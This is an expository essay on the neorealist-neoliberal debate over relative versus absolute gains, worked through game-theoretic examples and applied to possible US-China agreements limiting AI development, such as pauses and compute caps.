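# Relative gains concerns as an obstacle to international cooperation on AI

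## Absolute gains, relative gains and the dispute between two theories

In the study of international relations, a concern for relative gains is a state's worry that an agreement will benefit its partner more than itself. This worry can keep two states from signing an agreement that would leave both better off. Suppose states A and B each get 1 without an agreement, measured in money, territory, safety or another suitable unit. With the agreement, A gets 3 and B gets 5. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from the agreement compared with having none, so A gains 3 − 1 = 2 and B gains 5 − 1 = 4. A state's relative gain is its gain compared with its partner's. The two states were level before the agreement, and A is 2 behind after it.

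If A cares only about its own payoff, it will sign, because the deal raises that payoff from 1 to 3. If A also cares about the gap, it must weigh its gain of 2 against falling 2 behind B. If A dislikes each point of the gap as much as it values each point of its own payoff, the deal is worth nothing to it. If A dislikes the gap more than that, it will refuse. B gains in both absolute and relative terms, so it has no reason to hesitate.

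From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, neorealists and neoliberal institutionalists argued over how often states behave like the A that refuses. Neorealism holds that anarchy makes states guard their relative position, which limits cooperation. Neoliberal institutionalism holds that states mostly pursue absolute gains and can cooperate if someone detects and punishes cheating. Both theories treat states as rational and as the main actors, and both start from anarchy. In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements, rather than disorder. A firm can take a supplier that breaks a contract to court, but a state whose partner breaks a treaty has to respond itself, by protesting, retaliating or leaving.

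### Cheating, and how repetition can prevent it

Suppose that A and B sign a deal in which each promises to hold back in some way, and that each could break its promise while the other keeps it. If only one cheats, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, they are back to 1 each.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

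If B complies, A does better by cheating (6 against 3). If B cheats, A again does better by cheating (1 against 0). The same holds for B, so both cheat and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Powell (1994) points out in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that a player's best move in a single round does not depend on what it expects the other to do, so even a state certain that its partner would comply would cheat.

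Playing the game repeatedly changes the calculation. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats and never complies again after that. If A cheats, it gets 3 more in that round than it would have by complying, but in every later round it gets 1 instead of 3. If p is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). The threat of losing 2 in each of them is enough to deter A when 2p/(1 − p) is at least 3, which means a p of at least 0.6. B gains only 1 by cheating and loses 4 in each later round, so a p of 0.2 is enough to deter B. When p is above 0.6, both states comply without an authority to enforce the deal, because each expects to lose more in later rounds than it would gain by cheating. The state that gains less from the deal is harder to hold to it, even though neither state in this calculation cares about the gap between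 their gains.

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the political scientist Steven Miller (2024) works through a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 in total if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. But if both know that the third round is the last, both defect in it because they have no later cooperation to protect. Since they will defect in the third round whatever happens in the second, they also defect in the second, and by the same reasoning in the first.

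The threat also works only if the victim notices the cheating. If A's cheating stays hidden for one extra round, A collects its additional 3 twice before the punishment begins, and the chance of another round has to be about 0.77 to deter it, up from 0.6. Slow detection can therefore break a deal that quick detection would sustain, even if nothing else changes.

### The neoliberal case

The neoliberals set out to solve this part of the problem. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how cooperation can arise among egoists without a central authority. He had invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner, "tit for tat", was one of the simplest entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. This rule is milder than the one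 above, because it resumes cooperating after a cheating opponent does.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*, published the same year, applied the idea to states and institutions. Keohane deliberately started from realist assumptions to show that "the characteristic pessimism of Realism does not follow". Grieco (1988), *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, which became the main neorealist reply, collects the passages that state this aim. Keohane granted that states are selfish and that nobody governs them, but argued that they can still cooperate where their interests overlap and that institutions help them do so. An institution here is a standing set of rules that states have agreed on, often with an organisation attached, such as a trade regime with its dispute procedures or an arms treaty with its inspectors. In a passage Miller quotes, Keohane and Lisa Martin later wrote that institutions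 supply information, make negotiation easier, make promises more credible and give states an obvious point to coordinate on.

In terms of the game, inspectors shorten the time before a victim notices a defection, while regular meetings and a treaty of indefinite length make another round more likely. In a 1985 article, Axelrod and Keohane wrote that international regimes "link the future with the present". None of this requires an institution that can punish members, because the members punish each other by withdrawing their cooperation.

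The neoliberals thought that only some issues were prisoner's dilemmas. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarizes their view as the claim that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may each have a different strategic structure, which affects the chances of cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the introduction to a set of essays from this school, offers no formal proofs and looks for simple strategies that real governments could use to reach outcomes that benefit both sides. The school shared the assumption that each actor tries to maximize its own returns, which Arthur Stein, one of its members, acknowledged was a liberal assumption. Keohane thought that relative gains might impede cooperation only where states compete for "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson, also a member of the school,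 expected them to matter only in security relationships.

### The neorealist case

Kenneth Waltz had already argued the opposite in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the book that gave neorealism its shape. States that feel insecure, Waltz wrote, have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not only "Will both of us gain?" In Waltz's example, two states divide a gain two to one, as in the deal above, where B gains 4 and A gains 2. The state with the larger share may spend its surplus on a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. The partner need not be hostile now, because the problem for Waltz is each side's uncertainty about what the other will want and do later. A friendly government in B today therefore does little to reassure A about the next one.

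Grieco's article turned this into an objection to the neoliberals, who had taken anarchy to mean that nobody enforces promises. For realists it means, more gravely, that nobody prevents one state from attacking another. Grieco accepts that cheating is a serious obstacle and that institutions may reduce it, but argues that concern about relative gains remains an obstacle even if nobody cheats. If perfect inspectors kept A and B from ever cheating in the example, after ten rounds A would have 30 and B would have 50, compared with 10 each without the agreement. The inspectors would guarantee this gap of 20, because it grows with every round in which both sides keep their word.

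States that worry about relative gains need not be spiteful or obsessed with rank, though some contemporaries read the claim that way. Joanne Gowa suggested that a state of the kind Waltz described might display "negative altruism", taking pleasure in a widening difference between itself and others. Grieco rejected this description and called such states "defensive positionalists", which don't need to be ahead of anyone but fear that others will pull ahead and become stronger as a result. The strength of this fear varies, and Grieco expressed it as a coefficient on the gap in gains. It should be weak between states that have stopped expecting war with each other, as Canada and the United States have.

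The two theories disagree about which agreements should succeed, and Grieco lists several differences. Neoliberals expect agreements with a long future to do well because the prospect of future cooperation deters cheating, while realists look first at how unequal the gains are. In the ten-round example, a longer agreement both strengthens the deterrent and widens the gap in gains, so the same treaty clause can reassure a state worried about cheating and alarm one worried about relative gains. The theories also disagree about benefits that spill from one field into another, as when an industrial agreement helps both partners' armed forces. Neoliberals see the spillover as another reason to sign, while realists see another way for the partner's larger share to become dangerous.

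A state worried about cheating wants inspection, while a state worried about unequal gains wants compensation, which economists call a side payment. If B hands over 1 in each round, both states get 4. Grieco notes that special subsidies helped draw Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and that Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to win Norway's support for a regional economic union.

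The hard bargaining over shares in these cases proves less about relative gains than it seems to, because an A that cares only about its own total would also prefer 4 to 3 and might hold out, or threaten to refuse, to get it. Governments seldom face a choice that would separate the two motives, such as one between the original deal, with 3 for A and 5 for B, and another that gives each of them 3. A state that counts absolute gains would have no reason to prefer either deal, while one that counts relative gains would prefer the second, even though it leaves B worse off and A no better off. If its concern is strong enough, it would sign the second and refuse the first.

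Miller objects to the whole debate on related grounds. Anarchy is constant, since there has never been a world government, and a constant cannot explain why states cooperate in some years and fight in others. Each school also assumes what states want and then treats their behaviour as evidence for the assumption. This second objection comes from Powell, who argued that concern for relative gains results from a state's circumstances, above all whether force is usable, and that theorists should explain it rather than assume it. Neoliberals were also impatient with the debate, and Keohane and Martin (1995) called relative gains a "muddled question". These objections do not refute Waltz's worry, but they shift attention to the conditions that make it strong. Those conditions were already the main subject of *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between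 Grieco and two scholars who had built formal models of the problem, Powell and Snidal. Powell and Snidal each presented their work there as drawing on both realism and neoliberalism.

### Where an agreement on AI fits

An AI agreement here means a promise between states to limit what they do with AI. It might cap the computing power used to train a single model, pause the training of more capable models, or keep AI out of certain military decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Every party gains if the limits make an accident or an unintended war less likely. Both of the fears above apply. A state may suspect its partner of training a forbidden model in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which is the fear of cheating. It may also believe that its partner will comply fully and still benefit more.

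That second fear is hard to avoid when one party leads and the other follows, as with the United States and China. A freeze that both sides respect keeps the follower behind for as long as it lasts. The leader gives up the chance to extend its lead and may expect the follower to use the time to copy the leader's existing technology. Each government can therefore read the same text and conclude that it would gain less than the other. AI also falls within the exception that neoliberals allowed, since Lipson expected relative gains to matter in security relationships. Grieco wrote in 1988 that a demanding test of neoliberal theory would be to look for cooperation in military dealings between East and West, where it was least likely. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit military AI, or the training of the most capable models, would come close to that test.

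## How much weight a rival's gain carries, and how more states change it

Grieco turned the fear that a partner will gain more into a formula, so that one can work out how strong the fear has to be before it kills a deal. Let V be a state's own payoff and W its partner's. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco wrote the state's utility, meaning the value it puts on an outcome, as

U = V − k(W − V)

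The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains, or the weight it puts on each point of the gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff. At k = 2, being one point behind is as bad for the state as losing two points of its own payoff. If the state is ahead, W − V is negative, so the state values the outcome above its payoff. Grieco stressed the harm of falling behind more than the benefit of leading, but the formula gives both the same weight.

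In the deal that gives A 3 and B 5 instead of 1 each, A values signing at 3 − 2k and refusing at 1, so it signs as long as k is at most 1. B values signing at 5 + 2k, so it signs regardless of its k.

The state compares its own gain with the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds it. Any earlier gap doesn't affect this comparison, because it exists whether or not the state signs. A gains 2 and B gains 2 more than A, so the limit on k, the weight A puts on the gap, is 2/2 = 1. If B ended up with 4 instead of 5, the excess would be 1 and A would sign at any k up to 2. If B ended up with 9, the excess would be 6 and A would refuse at any k above a third.

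Grieco also stated the idea as a rule that a state will decline an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain relatively more. This rule can conflict with the formula. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner, where both get nothing without a deal. The first state would refuse under the rule because it would end up 35 behind, but it would accept under the formula with k = 0.7 because 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is more than zero. Lieshout concluded that the formula misrepresents realism. It seems more sensible to keep the formula and drop the rule, since a realist need not believe that states turn down large gains over small gaps.

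Lieshout's other, stronger objection is that Grieco compared the partners' gains with each other and neglected what would happen without a deal. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance and still join, if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same holds in a race. Suppose that B would climb from 1 to 4 by its own efforts if A refused. A would then value refusal at 1 − 3k and the deal at 3 − 2k, so it would sign at any k. When technology is moving fast, states seldom stand still without an agreement, so a state that worries about its rank needs to forecast the race as well as assess the treaty's terms.

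### Why rivals find promises harder to keep

Sensitivity to relative gains also raises the temptation to cheat, even when cooperation would benefit both states equally. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, each state might get 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Mutual compliance leaves no gap, so each state values it at 3 regardless of its sensitivity, k. A state values cheating alone at 5 + 5k, because it gains a lead of 5 as well as a payoff of 5.

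Suppose again that each state complies until the other cheats and never complies after that. A state that cheats gets 2 + 5k more in the first round and 2 less in every later round. To deter cheating, the chance of another round must be at least (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k). Economists call this chance the discount factor when it also covers impatience. The table gives this minimum and the minimum for A in the unequal deal, where a lone cheater gets 6.

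| k | Equal deal (3 each) | Unequal deal (3 for A, 5 for B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.78 | no chance is high enough |

At k = 1, repetition can still sustain the equal deal, but it needs a much longer future. The unequal deal breaks down, because A values compliance at 3 − 2 = 1, the same as mutual cheating, and so loses nothing if cooperation ends. B also becomes harder to keep in the deal, even though it gains more than A. Its minimum discount factor rises from 0.20 at k = 0 to 0.45 at k = 1, because it too places more value on the lead it would get by cheating alone.

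Slow detection also raises the minimum here. If cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the minimum becomes the square root of the figure in the table, so the equal deal at k = 1 needs 0.88 instead of 0.78. Two rivals therefore need quicker inspection than two friends would for the same treaty. In this calculation, concern about unequal gains makes cheating a bigger obstacle, whereas neoliberals and neorealists treated the two as separate.

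### What raises and lowers k

Grieco gave k no number. The article does say that k stays above zero even between allies, since nobody can be sure how long an alliance will last, though Grieco expected a state to mind a given gap less with an ally than with an antagonist. Grieco also expected k to be higher when

- the agreement concerns security and not prosperity;
- the state's relative power has been falling;
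- the partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities in the same field;
- the partner can easily carry those capabilities over into other fields.

Lieshout adds that this weight depends on the gap in power between the two states. A much stronger state has little to fear from a weak partner's gains, and the weak state will avoid starting a conflict. As the two become more equal, each starts to see even a small increase in the other's strength as a threat. An unpredictable international system makes this concern stronger. Lieshout also thought that successful cooperation reduces the sensitivity, because a state that has specialised and sunk costs into an arrangement comes to care more about its own gains from it.

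Every item on the list is a reason to expect a large k, but none gives a figure. A reader who already knows that a deal failed can therefore always find a k that explains the failure, which is Powell's objection to assuming the concern instead of explaining it. The list still implies some predictions, such as that allies will agree on trade more easily than adversaries will agree on arms, and Grieco went on to look for the effect in talks between the United States and Europe over trade barriers.

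### Two states and many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states may seek relative gains and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. Snidal's formula subtracts r times the partner's payoff (W) from the state's own (V). It ranks outcomes the same way as Grieco's if r = k/(1 + k), since Grieco's formula can be rewritten as (1 + k)V − kW and divided by 1 + k. A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and a k of 3 to an r of 0.75. At r = 1, the state cares only about the gap between the two payoffs.

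In the two-state case, Snidal agreed with the realists that relative gains impede cooperation, and thought they give a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. The effect is much weaker if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, for example, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Suppose both get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. When k = 0, neither side wants to defect on a cooperating partner, because 4 is more than 2. The defector's lead adds 2k to the value of defecting, so defecting becomes the better choice only when k exceeds 1, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone defector got 3, this would happen once k exceeded a third. Snidal found the same pattern across a set of standard symmetrical games, which become prisoner's dilemmas only when r is high.

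Even a high r may slow cooperation between two states without stopping it. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), simulated two governments that repeatedly negotiate over two issues. They start at 3 on each issue, and the fairest efficient compromise is 0.5 on each. In every round, each government picks a negotiator, and the two negotiators split the difference. If the governments care only about their own gains, the first round brings both issues down to 1.16, and the talks almost reach the compromise within ten rounds. If each government subtracts 0.9 of the other's gain from its own, which corresponds to a k of 9, they reach only 1.07 after ten rounds and 0.54 after fifty. The talks make no progress only if the coefficient is exactly 1.

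The difference comes from whom each government sends to negotiate. A government that gives its rival's gain this much weight first sends someone whose demands are about five times as high as its own real preference, while a government that ignores the rival's gain sends someone whose demands are a little over twice as high. Ebina warns that each further round then offers the governments little, so they may stop talking too soon, especially about security. The simulation also assumes that the issues stay the same during the talks, but AI would keep changing.

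Snidal's better-known result is for more than two states. Two states that sign a deal both gain on everyone who stays outside it. Suppose A compares itself with the average of all other states, and the deal gives A 2, B 4 and outsiders nothing. With only two states in the world, A loses 2 relative to B. With three, the others gain an average of 2 and A keeps its place. With five, the others gain an average of 1, so A moves up by 1. In general, A's position changes by 2 − 4/(n − 1), where n is the number of states. If k = 5, A refuses the deal in a world of two states and signs it in a world of three. In a world of five, its concern for relative gains is a reason to sign.

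Refusal also becomes more dangerous with three states. If A turns B down and B signs the same deal with C, B gains 4, C gains 2 and A gains nothing. A ends up 3 behind the average of the other two, whereas signing would have left it level with that average.

Grieco argued in 1988 that realists should welcome more partners in an agreement, because a larger group gives a state more chances to offset an unequal gain. Neoliberals tended to prefer fewer partners, because bargaining and spotting cheating are easier in a small group. Snidal went further than Grieco and argued that with enough states the realist objection loses most of its force.

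In their 1993 exchange, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with an additional proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. The exchange ended with each side holding to its view.

In the example above, concern about relative gains fades as more states join the comparison even though the deal is unequal, so the effect does not depend on the symmetry of Snidal's two-state games. That symmetry is an obvious target for Grieco's complaint, because partners who cooperate in those games gain equally, and realists worry mainly about a partner who gains more.

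The example also assumes that A minds every state's gain equally, and this assumption is harder to give up. Let w be the share of A's concern that falls on B, with the rest spread over outsiders. A's position then changes by 2 − 4w. If w is a half or less, A signs at any k. If w is three quarters, A signs only up to k = 2, and if w is 0.9, only up to k = 1.25, close to the limit of k = 1 in a two-state world. Adding a hundred small states changes nothing if A does not worry about them. Snidal allowed for this, writing that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation where a small number of states matter most.

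The number of states also affects what a state can achieve by refusing to cooperate. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that a state can rarely make itself safer by cutting economic ties when alliances are fluid, and predicted that fears of relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. That prediction has held up poorly for advanced technology, where the United States now restricts exports and screens investment on security grounds. The reasoning may still hold for goods that a rival can buy elsewhere, but it fails where one state or its allies control the supply.

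### Whether AI is a two-state case

Nearly every factor on Grieco's list points to a large k between the United States and China over AI. They are long-standing rivals, and both governments treat AI as a security matter. A general-purpose model can write commercial software and search a rival's networks for weaknesses, so gains in one field carry over into others. The two countries are also close enough in power for Lieshout's point to apply. Grieco thought states became more sensitive as their relative power fell, which would apply to an American government that sees its lead shrinking.

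Economists writing about AI have arrived at the same formula. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) mainly argues that people's limited capacity to check what AI systems do will hold back economic growth. When it discusses geopolitics, it defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. The rivalry coefficient ψ plays the same role as Snidal's r, so a ψ of 0.5 corresponds to a k of 1.

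Their version shows how rivalry affects a mutual pause, in which both sides stop advancing AI capabilities for a set period. If each of two rivals would otherwise add 4 points of capability during the pause, each gives up 4 points of its own and avoids a rival gain of 4, which it values at 4ψ. The net loss is 2 at ψ = 0.5 and only 0.4 at ψ = 0.9, so a modest gain in safety could outweigh it. A state that paused alone would lose the full 4. In Grieco's scaling, each state loses 4 from the balanced pause whatever the value of k, because the gap between them does not change. The two scalings rank outcomes identically when only capability counts, but they can differ once a state weighs capability against safety. A stronger rivalry does not make a balanced pause less attractive in either scaling.

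If a pause is unbalanced, so that the leader would have added 6 points and the follower 4, the leader's net loss is 6 − 4ψ. That is at least 2 even for a government that counts its rival's capability as heavily as its own. The follower's net loss is 4 − 6ψ, which becomes a gain once ψ passes two thirds. On these numbers, the follower might accept a pause out of rivalry alone, while the leader would need to believe that the pause prevented a real danger. The positions reverse if the follower has been growing faster, so the two governments can disagree in good faith about who benefits.

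Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms under competitive pressure will deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, since each firm keeps the profit and others share the risk. A government that held back unchecked systems alone would, like the state that pauses alone, lose capability while its rival lost nothing.

How much other countries weaken the rivalry depends partly on the kind of agreement. Snidal's argument suits agreements whose members gain something that outsiders do not, such as a trade pact or a shared research programme. Under limits on AI, by contrast, members give up progress while outsiders do not, and any safety benefit reaches everyone. If two of n states, A and B, each give up 4 points in a pause and the rest carry on, A's position relative to the average of the other states changes by −4 + 4/(n − 1). That is 0 with two states, −2 with three and −3 with five.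 More states can therefore make A less afraid of B but also make a pause between A and B alone less attractive.

Outsiders matter in this way only if they are close enough to the frontier for the members to worry about them. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes the United States and China as rival centres of one connected network. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India technological swing states, countries with real technical capacity and enough freedom to deal with both centres. They put off commitments, side with one power only on some issues, or try to bring the two sets of rules closer together. These states benefit from the rivalry, but it is hard to imagine Washington judging a treaty with Beijing by what India would gain from it. For the most capable systems, w is probably close to 1, where Snidal's result is least reassuring.

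Swing states may do more to reduce cheating than to ease concerns about relative gains. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a middle power with trusted institutions can certify and audit on their behalf. In the repeated game, this would speed up detection and so lower the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation, but it would not change the gap in gains.

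Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the two-state picture more than the swing states do. Tran, citing an earlier study, puts openly released language models five to twelve months behind the best proprietary ones on benchmarks. If A can copy part of what B gains, the gap shrinks and A's payoff rises. Suppose A recovers 1 of the 2 points by which B leads in the original deal. A then has 4 to B's 5, and would accept the deal with k as high as 3 instead of 1.

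The spread of AI advances to rivals reassures a follower more than a leader, and even the follower only partly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about how their leading models work and keep the parameters private, so a follower gets frontier technology that is some months old. A leader that sees rivals acquire its advances has less reason to accept a bargain in which it gives something up, because it expects to lose part of its lead anyway. Open models also bring outsiders closer to the frontier. Pausing AI development for a few months would hardly change the lead the United States and China have over everyone else, but a pause of years would give countries and companies working from open models time to catch up. The longer the pause, the harder it is for Washington and Beijing to leave the others out of the agreement.

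## Why the usability of force decides whether relative gains matter

Grieco's k and Snidal's r both represent a state's dislike of a gap in gains, but neither formula explains why the state dislikes it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), James Fearon objected that such a dislike cannot account for what realists most want to explain. Realists call anarchy tragic because it keeps states from outcomes that all of them would prefer. But if two states cared only about their position relative to each other, no such outcomes would exist, because any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other.

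At r = 1, when only the gap counts, the deal that gives A 3 and B 5 instead of 1 each is worth −2 to A and 2 to B. If A refuses, A avoids a loss of 2 and B misses a gain of 2. A deal that gave each of them 3 would be worth 0 to both, the same as no deal, so they would be indifferent to it. They would also be indifferent to an arms race that left them equally poor.

With a weaker taste for relative gains, the two states do lose something when they fail to agree, but it is harder to see why they would fail. B can hand over part of its gain until the shares are even, which in this deal means passing 1 to A, and an even gain is worth having at any k. The taste could still prevent a deal whose shares the partners cannot adjust, or make promises harder to keep by raising the value of the lead a cheater would get. It does not explain why fear of what its partner will do afterwards would lead a state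 to turn down a fair share of a deal that nobody will break.

In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that gains are always relative when states bargain over something worth fighting for, because a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India got less than it wanted, and Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a separate benefit. Miller is right about the division itself, but fighting over a border destroys things that both sides value, so both also gain from settling without a war. Bargaining models of war start from this combination of a fixed prize and a shared interest in not fighting over it.

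### Powell's reformulation

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to show that the same preferences could lead states to either the cooperation neoliberals expected or the conflict neorealists expected, depending on the constraints they faced.

Miller explains the idea with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they attribute the monopolist's higher price to its market rather than to greater greed. In Powell's model, the usability of force plays the part of the market. Force is usable to the extent that a state can gain from using or threatening it after counting the costs.

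The states in the model care only about their own payoffs. If the losses from fighting are too high for a threat to be worth making, a partner's larger gain does a state no harm, and the state can judge a deal by its own payoff. If those losses are low enough, the partner can turn its larger gain into force and take something later. The state's future payoff then depends on the gap in gains, and it may refuse a deal it would otherwise accept. Many of the differences between neoliberalism and neorealism become special cases of this model, which predicts a concern for relative gains under certain conditions.

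An ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot produce this result, because a state that does badly in one round still has all its options in the next. Miller points out that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The neoliberal case depends on the threat of retaliation, which deters only if the victim will still be able to retaliate.

### An example with a prize of 100

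The following example is simpler than Powell's model but works on the same principle. A and B share a prize worth 100, such as a disputed region, and each holds 50. If they fought over all of it, each would have an even chance of winning, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by c. War is therefore worth 50 − c to each, which is less than 50, so neither attacks.

A and B now consider a deal on a new technology that would give A 10 and B 20. B could also use the technology in weapons, which would raise its chance of winning a war to 0.75. War would then be worth 75 − c to B, so B could demand that much of the prize. A would give in, because it would keep 25 + c and fighting would be worth only 25 − c. The threat of war would change the division even though no war took place. With the 10 from the deal, A would end up with 35 + c. It has 50 without the deal, so it signs only if c is at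 least 15.

| Cost of fighting (c) | What B can demand | A's total with the deal | A's implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 35 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 2 |
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 50 | 1 |
| 20 | 55 | 55 | 0.5 |
| 25 or more | no more than its present 50 | 60 | 0 |

When c is 25 or more, B has no credible threat, since war would not give it more than it already holds. A keeps its whole gain of 10 and can ignore that B gained twice as much. When c is 20, A gives up 5 of the prize but still gains overall. When c is below 15, A refuses the deal because it would lose more of the prize than the deal is worth, not because it minds B's gain for its own sake.

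Powell (1996) similarly stated that the probability of war depends on the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. If the disparity is small, neither side would gain enough from fighting to cover the costs. In the example, the deal makes the distribution of power 75 to 25 and leaves the division of benefits at 50 to 50. B has no reason to threaten A unless this disparity of 25 exceeds c.

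The threshold of 15 assumes that B takes only what it could expect to win by fighting. If B could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would take almost 75 + c and leave A with little more than what A could expect from fighting. A would then sign only if B had no credible threat, which requires a c of at least 25. The threshold therefore lies between 15 and 25, and a state that expects to bargain badly in a later crisis has more reason to worry about its partner's gains today.

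This example is also a reply to Fearon's objection. When c is 5, A refuses and both states stay at 50. If B could commit never to use its new strength against A, the deal would leave A with 60 and B with 70. Both lose by failing to agree, even though neither cares about rank.

A may refuse the deal without being sure that B would exploit its advantage. With c at 5, B's demand would take 20 of the prize from A, while the deal gives A 10, so A refuses if it thinks the chance of such a demand is above 0.5. If fighting caused no losses (c = 0), a chance above 0.4 would be enough. This probability expresses Waltz's worry about what a later government will want. A low probability also explains why Canada can trade with the United States without much fear, though the American army is far stronger. The chance of an American attack has long seemed close to zero or, put differently, the political damage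 from one has seemed too great.

### Where Grieco's k comes from

In a note to the 1994 review, Powell suggested that Grieco's formula might be a reduced form, an equation that sums up the result of a longer process without showing the steps. In the example, the gap between the two gains is 10. When c is 5, A loses 20 points of the prize because of this gap, or 2 for each point of the gap, so k is 2. Grieco's formula then gives 10 − 2 × 10 = −10, which matches A's loss from signing. The last column of the table gives k for each cost of fighting. It reaches 1 when c is 15, and 1 is also the limit that Grieco's formula sets for a deal in which a state gains 10 and its partner gains 20.

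Powell objected that Grieco seemed to treat the formula as true of every model, when some models may need a separate term for relative gains and others may not. Powell also notes that an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. The technology deal gives 10 to A and 20 to B, but it is also a move in the contest over the prize. Someone who looked only at the deal would think a state strangely disliked its partner's success.

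If k is a reduced form, it depends on circumstances and can change even when what the state wants does not. If the prize is worth 200, the same shift in the odds moves 50 of it instead of 25, so k rises by 2.5 at every low value of c. It also rises if B can turn a given gain into more military strength. This accounts for several items on Grieco's list, such as greater sensitivity over security and over gains that a partner can convert into capabilities. The kind of gain matters too. Suppose B's 20 comes from continuing trade, which a war would end. B would then lose another 20 by fighting and could demand only 55 − c, so A would sign even if fighting cost nothing. Know-how doesn't protect A in this way, because B keeps it after a war begins.

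A reduced form can also mislead because the weight on the gap need not be constant. Grieco's formula lowers a state's utility for every point of the gap, starting with the first. In the example, B has no credible threat until its advantage outweighs what it would lose by fighting, so small gaps do not hurt A.

Suppose c is 10 and the two states split the deal into five equal stages. Each stage gives A 2 and B 4 and raises B's chance of winning by 0.05. After two stages, that chance is 0.6 and war is worth only 50 to B, so A has gained 4 and lost nothing. The third stage would give A another 2 but let B demand 5 of the prize. A therefore agrees to two stages and stops, although it would have refused all five as a single package. Someone who observed only the first two stages would conclude that A cares only about absolute gains, while someone who observed only the third would conclude that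 A puts a weight of 2.5 on each point of the gap, even though A's preferences never changed. This may be one reason why case studies in this debate so often support the theory their author started with.

### Why a promise from B may not be enough

An obvious remedy is for B to pay A before the odds change. At a c of 5, A needs another 10 to be no worse off than without the deal. B can easily afford this, since it gains 20 from the deal and could take another 20 of the prize. But suppose that B's gain arrives at 2 a year for ten years and the odds change after three. Even if B hands over everything it earns, A will have received only 6 by then, and B, now the stronger side, will have no reason to go on paying. A can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer that B keep its word, but B cannot ensure that doing so will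 still be in its interest later.

The idea comes from research on why states fight at all. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked what stops leaders from reaching it. He argued that miscalculation from lack of information and disagreement about relative power address this question, while three familiar explanations do not: anarchy, an expectation that the benefits of war will exceed its costs, and the wish to fight a rising rival before it grows stronger. The first two explanations also apply to deals. If A overestimates what the technology will do for B's army, it may refuse a deal that would have been safe. B can hardly correct the mistake by playing down its prospects, because it would say the same if it expected a large advantage.

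Commitment problems can cause conflict without mistakes of this kind, even if each side knows everything about the other. Powell (2004) observed that recent formal work on the causes of war had focused almost entirely on differences in information, while a growing body of research in other parts of political science and economics explained inefficient conflict by broken or untrustworthy promises. Powell (2006) classified several explanations of war as commitment problems and found that each depends on large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

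One of them is the pre-emptive attack. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of winning an ordinary war, but a 0.6 chance if they strike first. If c is 5, each expects 55 from a surprise attack, so they would need 110 between them to prefer peace, and the prize is only 100. Each would gladly promise not to strike first, but neither could rely on the other's promise. If c is 10 or more, an even split is again enough to keep both from attacking.

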